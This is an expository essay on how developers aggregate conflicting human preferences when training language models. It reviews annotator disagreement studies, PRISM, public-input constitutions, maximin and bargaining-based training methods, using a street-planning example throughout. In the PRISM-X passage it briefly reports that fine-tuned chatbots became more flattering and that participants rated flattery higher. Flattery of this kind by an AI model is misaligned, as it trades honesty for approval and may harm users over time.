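Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that developers should preserve it. But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, even though it also reduces them to one number. Retaining some trace of how far people disagreed seems to help, and a majority vote discards this information. If two people rate an answer 1 and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 1 and the average is about 2.3.

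The version that required full agreement probably did poorly simply because raters differed on about 85% of answers, which left only about 15% to train on.

Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 24.2 points after training on five-point ratings, 22.5 on three-point ratings and 19.8 on yes-or-no ratings. The yes-or-no version also left out all neutral ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

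Toxicity is a convenient test because nearly everyone wants less of it. Majority voting did worse on this shared goal, so developers have a reason to avoid it even if they aren't concerned about minorities. But the experiment doesn't show that minorities fare better when their ratings are kept, because averaging, which leaves out the ramps in the street example, was almost the best method here.

### PRISM and its follow-up

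The best-known dataset of people disagreeing about chatbots is PRISM, from 2024. In it, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings of the models' answers. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can study whose preferences a model serves.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back two years later, and 530 took part. Each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second had a description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers had trained the third on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the fourth on the same ratings, adding a small component that adapted to each person.

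Participants who saw one answer from each of the four models chose the individually adapted model 32% of the time, the pooled model 28%, the ordinary model 22%, and the model with a personal description 18%. After full conversations, they rated the adapted model 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, but only 1.5 points above the pooled one.

So pooling many people's preferences made the average participant only slightly worse off. This supports using a single model, at least for everyday conversation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the pooled model can adapt to different people too. People who want different things often ask about different topics, and a model can learn what people who raise a given topic tend to like. PRISM also has only about 46 ratings per person from which to learn individual preferences. A few people could gain a lot from personalisation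 even if the average gain is small.

Participants partly rewarded length. An extra 100 characters in the first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of that answer being chosen. The fine-tuned models were also more flattering, and participants tended to rate flattering answers higher. Kirk and colleagues worry that this could harm users in the long run.

They also tested whether a language model could stand in for the participants. GPT-4o played each participant, based on their profile, and talked to the same four chatbots. Its overall ranking of the chatbots matched the participants', but it picked the individual participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A simulation can therefore get the average right while getting most individuals wrong, which is a serious weakness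 if the goal is to learn what a minority wants.

Another possible reason why personal adaptation achieves so little is that people can only choose among the answers they see, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers selected to reflect different values, for example a religious or a secular response to someone's loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

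If a developer draws four answers from one of these models, the set includes one that reflects traditional values only about 15% of the time. When it doesn't, someone who would have preferred such an answer can't show it. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn these preferences even from PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models. They raised the figure to 60% by asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values, and used this method to collect a new dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The same problem arises in the street example if the tool never proposes a package with ramps, because then no vote or rating can reveal that the wheelchair user wants them.

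### What developers do with conflicting public input

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles used to train a model. Participants needed some familiarity with generative AI. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a platform that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote.

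Polis found two groups of participants. Anthropic kept only statements with enough support in both, so a larger group couldn't outvote a smaller one. However, this rule also removed the main conflicts. Some statements put the common good above individual rights and others put individual liberty first, but neither kind made it into the constitution. Views held by only a few people in either group also had little chance of being included.

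The public's constitution did include some minority needs, such as a principle that answers should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, with a particularly large reduction for disability, and people found it just as helpful. This suggests that a majority will often support a minority's need when they don't have to give anything up. On the street, most residents might well agree that there should be ramps. The conflict starts when ramps compete with terraces for the same money, and a procedure that drops conflicting statements can't resolve it.

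OpenAI ran a similar exercise for its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of sensitive prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

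An average agreement rate of 80% could hide a group that mostly disagrees. For example, the average would be 80% if a tenth of participants agreed 20% of the time and the rest agreed about 87% of the time.

Researchers and a language model drafted changes where the crowd disagreed with the document, and staff reviewed the drafts. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask the participants whether the drafts matched what they had meant. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with each other to future research.

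Part of that research, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), used the same pool of participants to study why people prefer one answer to another. Participants rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers published the results in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, about fifteen per prompt. The core version keeps up to four that have high average ratings and don't conflict.

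For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted relevant Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Both criteria are in the full version but not the core version. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives. The street example shows why, since choosing the three measures with the highest average utility per person keeps trees (3.0), benches (1.9) and terraces (1.8) but drops ramps (0.9).

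The full version gives minority views more room, but how much they count still depends on its scoring rule. For each criterion an answer meets, the rule adds the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person rates 10 counts as much as one that sixteen people rate 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. This gives an intense individual preference far more weight than an ordinary average would, which could protect someone with an unusual need but also reward someone who exaggerates.

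In tests on new answers, the two versions matched the crowd's overall ranking on 75% and 76% of comparisons. The core version could still be missing something important, because the test compares each score with an average of everyone's rankings, and losing a criterion that matters to only a few people would barely affect the result. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time. Where preferences are split, Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups or under different weightings instead of one definitive ranking.

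Public input remains advisory. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists it as one of several sources of changes, along with safety policy and problems that staff find in testing. Employees from several departments approve the final text, and members of the public can't block a change that leaves them worse off.

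## Would a different formula for the score fix it?

Most of these procedures average people's judgements at some point, and in the example of the street with ten users, an average leaves out the ramps. A developer could keep the single score but compute it differently, for example by maximising the utility of whoever does worst. The best argument against changing the formula this way is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem shows that utilities should be added up, given premises that look hard to deny.

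### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options whose result is uncertain. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Each person therefore has a utility function whose probability-weighted average puts lotteries in that person's order.
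- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also finds it strictly better, it is better overall. Economists call this condition ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

From these premises it follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

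An example from Halpern and colleagues shows why. It compares an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. With two neighbours, the options are (2, 2) and (3, 1), and we can add the mirror image (1, 3). A coin toss between (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives each neighbour an expected utility of 2, so neither cares whether they get the toss or (2, 2). By ex ante Pareto, the toss and (2, 2) are equally good overall. Under expected utility theory, the overall value of the toss is halfway between the values of (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the neighbours count equally, those two have the same value, so (3, 1) must be exactly as good as (2, 2). Adding the utilities gives the same result, because both options total 4, but multiplying them ranks (2, 2) higher, with 4 against 3. Anyone who prefers (2, 2) because it is more equal has to reject one of the premises.

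### The weights, and what the numbers measure

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the street example, if everyone's units count equally, ABC totals 67 and ACD totals 58. If the wheelchair user's units count more than 2.5 times as much as anyone else's, ACD has the higher total. So a planner can accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still recommend either package.

Choosing the weights means comparing one person's gains with another's. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons against the many economists who reject them, partly because questions about equality and distribution can't be answered without them. As a possible common unit, he uses the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. One difficulty is that a person who notices finer differences would have more units at stake.

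Economists also dispute what Harsanyi's utilities, which come from choices between gambles, measure for a single person. A utility of 6 for ABD means that the wheelchair user would be equally happy with ABD for certain or a gamble with a 5/6 chance of ACD, worth 7, and a 1/6 chance of ABC, worth 1. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that such a number needn't measure well-being, so a sum of these numbers needn't be a sum of well-being. For example, a cautious person and a bold one might benefit equally from the ramps but accept different gambles.

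Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity, so there was no independent scale for him to get wrong. In her view, he proposed a way to make the notion precise and then showed what followed from it. If she is right, this part of the dispute is about the meaning of words. It still matters to developers, because the ratings and rankings that AI companies collect don't involve gambles, so Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add up ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

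### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise about the overall ranking in 1967. Suppose a street has two wheelchair users, in different houses, and the city can afford only one ramp. It can give the ramp to the first house or toss a coin to decide. If both people would benefit equally, Harsanyi's premises imply that the two options are equally good, because either result of the toss has the same value. Diamond thought the toss was better, since it gives both people a chance.

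A defender of the theorem can reply that the results aren't the same. Losing a fair draw differs from being passed over, and a full description of the outcome would include that difference. This reply saves the premise but weakens the conclusion, because the utilities being added must now include judgements about fairness, which the sum was supposed to make unnecessary.

Egalitarians can also object to ex ante Pareto. In the two-neighbour case, the coin toss gives both neighbours the same prospects as (2, 2), but it always leaves one at 3 and the other at 1. Someone who cares about how people end up can prefer (2, 2), even though neither neighbour does. The disagreement is about whether equality of chances or equality of results matters, and for a street that the city will rebuild only once, the results last for decades.

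### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's formula also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when they don't. Two parties jointly own a machine that makes a series of decisions for them, and they want a Pareto efficient policy, one that can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off. Critch proves that such a policy must, at every step, choose the action that maximises

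w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are starting weights, P is the probability of everything the machine has observed so far under a party's beliefs, and E is the utility that party now expects from the action. Since P falls faster for the party whose predictions are worse, priority shifts towards the party that predicted better. If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

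In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. With equal fixed weights, the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. But both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, because each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. The shifting weights produce this bet. If the camera shows red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake, which scores 13.5, rather than splitting it, which scores 10.

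The bet looks good to both of them only because at least one of them is wrong. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, which is less than they would get from splitting. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final word on their own tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. On that view, everyone's support for a plan is weak evidence that it is good if their reasons are incompatible.

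The result is also awkward for someone with an unusual need. Suppose a planning tool manages a street for years, and the wheelchair user underestimates how many customers the terraces will attract. From then on, under Critch's rule, the tool would give less weight to everything the wheelchair user wants, including ramps, even though the need for ramps hasn't changed.

Critch presents efficiency as only a minimum requirement. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also efficient, and an efficient policy can leave someone worse off than they would be with no agreement. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them, and it doesn't give the parties a reason to report honestly.

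### Norms instead of sums

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim of maximising aggregate preferences, whatever the formula, partly because the preferences developers collect may not reflect welfare or what people find acceptable. For example, a rater may judge which answer is less harmful, but training treats that judgment as an overall preference. They also argue that optimising aggregate preferences is computationally intractable and rewards misreporting, and that a single aggregate does not suit the many uses of AI or people's divergent interests.

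In their alternative, stakeholders negotiate norms for each kind of system. This draws on contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that principles are justified if each person affected could accept them. One such norm would require a planning tool to include step-free access in every plan. In the street example, this rules out ABC, however high its average.

The access norm still leaves three packages, and ACD's average is only 0.1 higher than ABD's. Unless people also agree on a norm about benches, that small difference in the formula's result determines whether each senior gets 7 or 3. It's also not obvious why the majority residents should accept the access norm, since each of them gives up 3 units compared with ABC. A contractualist would compare complaints one by one instead of adding them. The largest individual loss is 3 if ACD is chosen over ABC and 6 if ABC is chosen over ACD.

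Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their paper a research agenda and don't claim that its arguments are decisive. Some of the alternatives they list stay close to aggregation, such as collecting people's moral judgements in ways that give priority to the worse off.

### From the sum to the minimum

Harsanyi had a second argument for the sum, in which an observer ranks societies without knowing which member they will be. On the street, an observer with an equal chance of being any of the ten users expects a utility of 6.7 from ABC and 5.8 from ACD, so they choose ABC. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, but argued that people behind it would focus on the worst position they might end up in. This leads to maximin, the rule that maximises the lowest utility. Under this rule, the choice is ACD, where nobody gets less than 5. Greaves points out that Harsanyi's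 observer follows standard decision theory, unlike the people behind Rawls's veil.

Maximin can't choose between options under which the worst-off do equally well. Suppose ramps turn out to be impossible. ABC would then leave the wheelchair user with 1, as would trees and benches without terraces, or terraces and benches without trees. Maximin ranks all three equally, even though ABC is better for the majority residents and at least as good for the seniors. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on, and here it picks ABC.

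The sum and the minimum are the ends of a family of welfare functions. Each function raises every person's utility to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to low utilities. As p approaches 0, the formula ranks options by the product of utilities, which bargaining theory also uses. As p falls without limit, the formula approaches the minimum.

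On the street, moving towards the minimum makes little difference at first. If the formula counts persons, ABC wins at every p from 1 down to about −0.2, which is past the product (p = 0), and ACD wins only below that. Counting each group once has a much larger effect, as this table of winners and runners-up shows.

| Formula | Counting persons | Counting each group once |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | ABC 67, ACD 58 | ACD 19, ABD and BCD 16 |
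| Product | ABC 56.6 million, ACD 37.5 million | ACD 245, BCD 140 |
| Minimum | ACD 5, BCD 4 | ACD 5, BCD 4 |

In this example, a developer who wants to protect minorities gets the ramps built by counting groups instead of persons, even with a sum, but not by switching to a product while still counting persons. The sum over groups is also compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, because it is a weighted sum over persons in which the wheelchair user counts six times as much as a majority resident.

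These formulas need different kinds of comparability. If the wheelchair user answers on a scale ten times as long, all the products grow by the same factor, so the product's choice stays the same. The minimum, however, now picks ABC, because the wheelchair user appears to get 10 from it and the lowest utility under ABC becomes the seniors' 6. The product's weakness is that it needs a meaningful zero. If the wheelchair user added 16 to all four of their answers, the product over groups would choose ABC too.

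### How the groups are drawn

Counting groups protects a minority only if the planner puts that minority in a separate group. Suppose the city records only age. The wheelchair user, who is not a senior, then belongs to a group of seven with the majority residents. This group's average utility is 7 for ABC and about 5.3 for ACD, while the seniors get 6 from ABC and 7 from ACD. ABC now has the highest sum, product and minimum across groups, because the wheelchair user's loss is again hidden in an average.

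Splitting groups can also change the result. If the planner divides the majority residents into shop owners, parents and students, with the same utilities as before, the sum over groups becomes 31 for ABC, 30 for ABD and 29 for ACD. The product is now narrowly highest for ABD, and only the minimum is still highest for ACD. If the city adds or multiplies group utilities, people who want terraces therefore have a reason to organise as several groups.

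These choices also affect trained models. Cai and colleagues find in their survey that welfare-based and group-based training methods can reduce the dominance of large groups, but that the results depend strongly on the chosen welfare function. Shirali and colleagues regard that choice as a social and policy question, not a purely technical one.

### What maximin can cost

Under maximin, any gain to the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to people who are better off. Suppose one option gives a million people 100 units each and one person 1 unit, while another gives everyone 1.1 units. Maximin ranks the second option higher, even though a million people would each get nearly 99 units less and one person would get only 0.1 more.

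Rawls could answer that he proposed his principle for a society's basic institutions and goods such as income and opportunities, so it needn't apply to every street. This answer doesn't help a developer who uses maximin to train a model on every prompt.

Every version except the minimum has the opposite problem. If all utilities are above zero and the formula counts persons, very small gains can outweigh one person's large loss when enough people receive them. Lowering p only raises the number of people needed. A middle value of p therefore doesn't remove the dilemma, though it may avoid both extremes in the cases that arise in practice.

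Another option is to measure how much each group loses compared with its own best outcome. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, call this loss "regret" and train a model to minimize the largest regret of any group. On the street, the largest regret is 6 for ABC, 4 for ABD, 3 for ACD and 4 for BCD, so the method chooses ACD. The calculation resembles the contractualist's comparison of complaints.

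Maximin and minimising regret differ when little can be done for someone. If one resident gets at most 1 from any package, that resident alone determines the choice under maximin, even if the packages differ for them by only a hundredth of a unit. Under minimising regret, they have little influence, because they lose little whichever package is chosen. This avoids some waste, but it also gives no priority to someone for being badly off under every option.

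### Training on the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned maximin into a training method for language models. The method first groups annotators using only their answers. It starts with a rough reward model for each group, assigns each annotator to the group whose model best predicts their choices, refits each model on its group's data, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

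The paper also contains what it calls an impossibility result for ordinary RLHF. It compares the model trained on everyone's pooled data with a model made only for one group, and proves that the pooled model falls short, by that group's standards, by at least an amount proportional to

ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small and unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed shortfall. The name promises too much, however. If two groups want different things, no shared model can match both of their tailored models, and this includes a model trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The theorem shows that pooling has a cost for minorities, but it doesn't show that another formula removes it.

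The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted the choices of the group labelled the minority 70% of the time. Its accuracy for the minority fell to 49% when the majority was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when the majority was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

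Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained versions of Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with the untrained original, again with GPT-4 as judge. Across three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original's 56% to 60% of the time. It preferred the answers of a single-reward model trained on ten-to-one data 45% to 46% of the time. The majority preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original's 55% to 58% of the time and the single-reward model's 54% to 56% of the time, so it didn't lose from the change.

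But the MaxMin model seems to have learned from data split evenly between the groups. A single-reward model that also learned from evenly split data won 52% to 54% of the time with the same minorities. Balanced data alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in two of the three pairs. The test used only fifty prompts, so the rest of the improvement is uncertain.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF with a small minority. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews for a majority that likes short reviews and a minority that mostly likes positive ones. MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority an average score of 0.673 when it supplied 20% of the data and 0.590 when it supplied 1%. The same formula would have reached 0.808 with perfect knowledge of what both groups wanted.

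The formula is the same in all three cases, so the loss comes from the estimates that go into it. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone, and a small group provides little data. Mukherjee and colleagues' method therefore learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons, and uses each group's data only to estimate how much the group cares about each feature. The method scored 0.725 at 20% and 0.687 at 1%.

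A second test used school mathematics problems. The majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic explanations.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped when the minority was small, but separate reward models did better once the minority's share reached 15%. The scores don't rise steadily with that share, so individual figures may be somewhat unreliable.

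In both tests, the two groups shared some preferences. The minority in the film review test also cared somewhat about length, and everyone in the mathematics test wanted correct answers. But the other users of the street care little about ramps, so their comparisons contain little information about which ramps are usable. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to.

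Even with perfect information, these methods maximise each group's average reward over the model's random choices. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a planning tool trained this way on the street would recommend ACD about 62% of the time, ABD 24% and ABC 14%. Every group's average reward would then be about 5.9, compared with a minimum of 5 if the tool always chose ACD. This may be a good compromise for a chatbot that answers thousands of people, but for one street it is a lottery in which the wheelchair user has a one-in-seven chance of getting no ramps. Developers therefore face Diamond's question about chances and results when they choose how to train the model.

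### What one comparison per person can't reveal

A developer can maximise the worst group's utility, or reduce inequality, only if the data show how utilities differ between people. Often the data don't show this, because the developer has only one comparison from each annotator or has no record of which annotator made each comparison.

Suppose that in one town, half the people want more ramps, half want fewer, and nobody cares about terraces. In another town, half want more terraces, half want fewer, and nobody cares about ramps. Any comparison between two plans splits both towns 50–50. Average utility gives no reason to prefer any plan in either town, but an egalitarian would leave the ramps alone in the first town and the terraces alone in the second, since changing them pleases half the people at the expense of the other half. If each person makes only one comparison, the answers from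 the two towns look identical, however many people respond.

We can tell the two towns apart by asking each person whether they would like more ramps and more terraces, and also whether they would like more ramps and fewer terraces. In the first town, each person gives the same answer to both questions, while in the second, each person says yes to exactly one. Each question on its own splits both towns evenly, so only the way each person's two answers go together distinguishes the towns.

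Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version. They model each person's utility for an option as a weighted sum of the option's features, with weights specific to that person. One comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest total utility, but not to measure how utilities vary. Two are enough to work out the entire distribution of preferences, and therefore the best option under any welfare function.

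If the questions point in every direction in the space of features, one answer per person is enough to find the average person's weights. Adding up the directions in which one person says yes gives an arrow that points the same way as their weights, so adding up everyone's answers gives the average. Measuring how much weights vary between people requires products of two answers by the same person, so one answer each isn't enough.

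Other small changes to the questions also work. Ge and colleagues show that a single graded comparison is enough if people say whether their preference exceeds a fixed strength. Chidambaram and colleagues find that asking each person to pick a favourite from three answers instead of two can be enough under a similar model with noisy choices. Halpern and colleagues add that the time people take to answer may reveal something about how strongly they feel.

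The positive results depend on demanding conditions. Utility must be linear in known features, the developer must be able to ask about nearly any combination of features, and very many people must answer. Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude, meaning that everyone's preferences are equally strong in total. This explains how they can recover total utility from one comparison per person, even though Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons aren't always enough to recover it. Shirali and colleagues likewise conclude that training a single model towards average utility requires information about the annotators.

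The assumption matters for the wheelchair user. If a ramp were worth 60 to them instead of 6, the total over persons would be 112 for ACD and 67 for ABC. But they would answer comparisons almost as before, so once the method scales everyone's weights to the same length, ABC again has the higher total. A second comparison would show that this person wants something different from the others, but not that they have ten times as much at stake.

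Comparisons can also miss an egalitarian view that someone holds about other people. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two goods to hand out, one at a time, to two recipients. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one. Asked only who should get the first good, the egalitarian has no preference, because either answer can be part of an equal division. The same is true of the second good. A city that asks residents about one street at a time could therefore fail to learn that they want improvements spread fairly across neighbourhoods, however many honest answers it collects.

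## How does bargaining choose an outcome?

A welfare function ranks packages by what each group ends up with. Bargaining theory also uses what each group would have without an agreement. Measuring utility from this default outcome gives the product of utilities the meaningful zero it lacked. If the wheelchair user adds 16 to every answer, their utility for the default outcome also rises by 16, so their gain from an agreement stays the same.

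### Feasible outcomes and a default

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) describes two people who can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. It models their situation as a set of feasible outcomes and a default outcome, d. Each outcome is written as a list of utilities, one per party. A party's gain from an outcome is its utility there minus its utility at d, and a party that would lose from an outcome can refuse it. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an outcome for every such problem.

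Bargaining theory usually assumes that the parties can mix outcomes, either by carrying out each one in part or by drawing lots between them. For example, a city deciding whether to build ramps on thirty similar streets can build them on twenty. If only one street were in question, the city could mix the outcomes only by drawing lots to decide whether to build a ramp there.

### Nash's solution and its four conditions

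The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, which for two parties is (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂). It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Pareto efficiency.** No other feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility doesn't change which outcome the rule picks.
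- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one and the default remain, the choice stays the same.

The lecture notes *Bargaining* give a short proof. It starts by rescaling both parties' utilities so that the default is (0, 0) and the outcome with the highest product is (½, ½). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 1, because mixing a little of it with (½, ½) would give a higher product. The proof then adds outcomes to make the feasible set symmetric, keeping every total at or below 1. In this larger problem, any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must pick (½, ½). Independence means that the rule still picks it when the added outcomes are removed, and scale invariance means that it picks the same outcome in the original units.

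The product of the parties' gains depends on the proportion by which each gain changes. If the default is an unbuilt street, moving from ABC to ACD multiplies each majority resident's gain by 5/8, each senior's by 7/6 and the wheelchair user's by 7. If the three groups count as equal parties, the product becomes about five times as large.

Independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Critics argue that a party's best possible outcome affects what it can reasonably ask for, even if nobody expects it to get that outcome. Mariotti shows that the Nash solution doesn't depend on this condition. A principle from theories of distributive justice can replace it. This principle rules out an outcome if another one, possibly after swapping who gets which utility, would be better for someone and worse for no one.

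### Equal fractions and equal gains

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that does depend on each party's best possible outcome. It gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any acceptable agreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If the fractions can't be equal, the usual extension maximises the smallest one. On the street, again starting from nothing, the majority residents could gain at most 8 each, and the seniors and the wheelchair user at most 7. ACD gives the majority residents 63% of their maximum and the others 100%. The smallest fraction is 50% under BCD, 43% under ABD and 14% under ABC, so the rule picks ACD.

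In place of independence, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule satisfies individual monotonicity. This requires that if new outcomes become possible, and the second party can now get at least as much as before for any utility the first might get, the second party should not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. If two parties can choose (10, 0), (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) or any mixture, and get nothing without agreement, Nash's rule picks (7.5, 7.5). If (10, 7) also becomes possible, Nash's rule picks that instead, because the product of the two utilities is 70 rather than 56.25, and the second party loses half a unit. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule then gives both parties about 7.7.

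The egalitarian solution applies maximin to gains. It gives everyone the same gain, or maximises the smallest gain if equality would leave possible gains unused. It belongs to the family of rules in Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), which fix the ratio between the parties' gains in advance.

| Solution | Rule | Needs interpersonal comparability? | Condition it gives up |
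|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | No | Individual monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of best possible gains | No | Independence |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | Yes | Scale invariance |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* concludes that no solution is clearly best, since each lacks something people might want from a fair procedure.

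A rule that avoids comparing people also ignores some differences between them, such as one person having far more at stake than anyone else. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still respond to how much more someone wants one thing than another. For example, when Nash's rule weights groups by size, it picks ABC on a single street, but it would pick ACD if ramps were worth 10 to the wheelchair user instead of 6 and benches were still worth 1.

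Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, thought that negotiation makes utilities comparable because bargainers have to decide how badly they want each thing. Their decisions reveal what they will give up to get something, which depends on what they have as well as how badly they want it.

### The street under two defaults

Suppose first that the city builds nothing unless the groups agree. Everyone's default utility is then 0, so gains equal utilities, and Nash's rule gives the same results as the product of utilities did. The outcome is ACD if the groups are equal parties, and ABC if the product includes each group's gain once per member.

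Now suppose that each group may spend its share of the budget if there is no agreement. The majority residents have 6 and buy trees for 4. The seniors have 3 and buy benches. The wheelchair user has 1 and can afford nothing. Everyone benefits from whatever the others build, so the default utilities are 5 for each majority resident, 6 for each senior and 1 for the wheelchair user. This default depends on members of a group pooling their money. If the ten people each had to spend their one unit alone, they couldn't buy anything, and the default would again be an unbuilt street.

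The groups have now spent 7 of the 10 units and are bargaining over the other 3, which would buy either terraces, giving ABC, or ramps, giving ACD. Terraces add 3 for each majority resident and nothing for anyone else. Ramps add 1 for each senior and 6 for the wheelchair user, but nothing for the majority. ABD and BCD are unacceptable because each would leave some group below its default. On a single street, then, every acceptable package leaves someone without a gain, so the products of the gains are all 0 and Nash's rule doesn't determine which package to pick.

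With many similar streets, the city can build ACD on a share t of them and ABC on the rest. The average gains are 3(1 − t) for each majority resident, t for each senior and 6t for the wheelchair user. The product of these gains, 18t²(1 − t), is largest at t = 2/3. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule divides each gain by its maximum of 3, 1 or 6 and requires these fractions to be equal. The fractions are 1 − t, t and t, so the rule selects t = 1/2. Maximizing the smallest gain gives t = 3/4, where 3(1 − t) = t.

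| Solution | Streets with ramps | Each M | Each S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2/3 | 6 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Egalitarian | 3/4 | 5.75 | 6.75 | 5.5 |

This example also illustrates the dispute over independence. If the city allows terraces on at most half of its streets, an even split between ABC and ACD is still possible, and Nash's rule still chooses it. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule moves to ramps on two thirds of the streets, because the majority's largest possible gain falls from 3 to 1.5.

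The next table keeps Nash's formula and changes the default and the weights.

| Default | Weights | One street | Many streets: share with ramps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing built | Groups equal | ACD | 100% |
| Nothing built | By group size | ABC | 31% |
| Groups spend their shares | Groups equal | No choice | 67% |
| Groups spend their shares | By group size | No choice | 40% |

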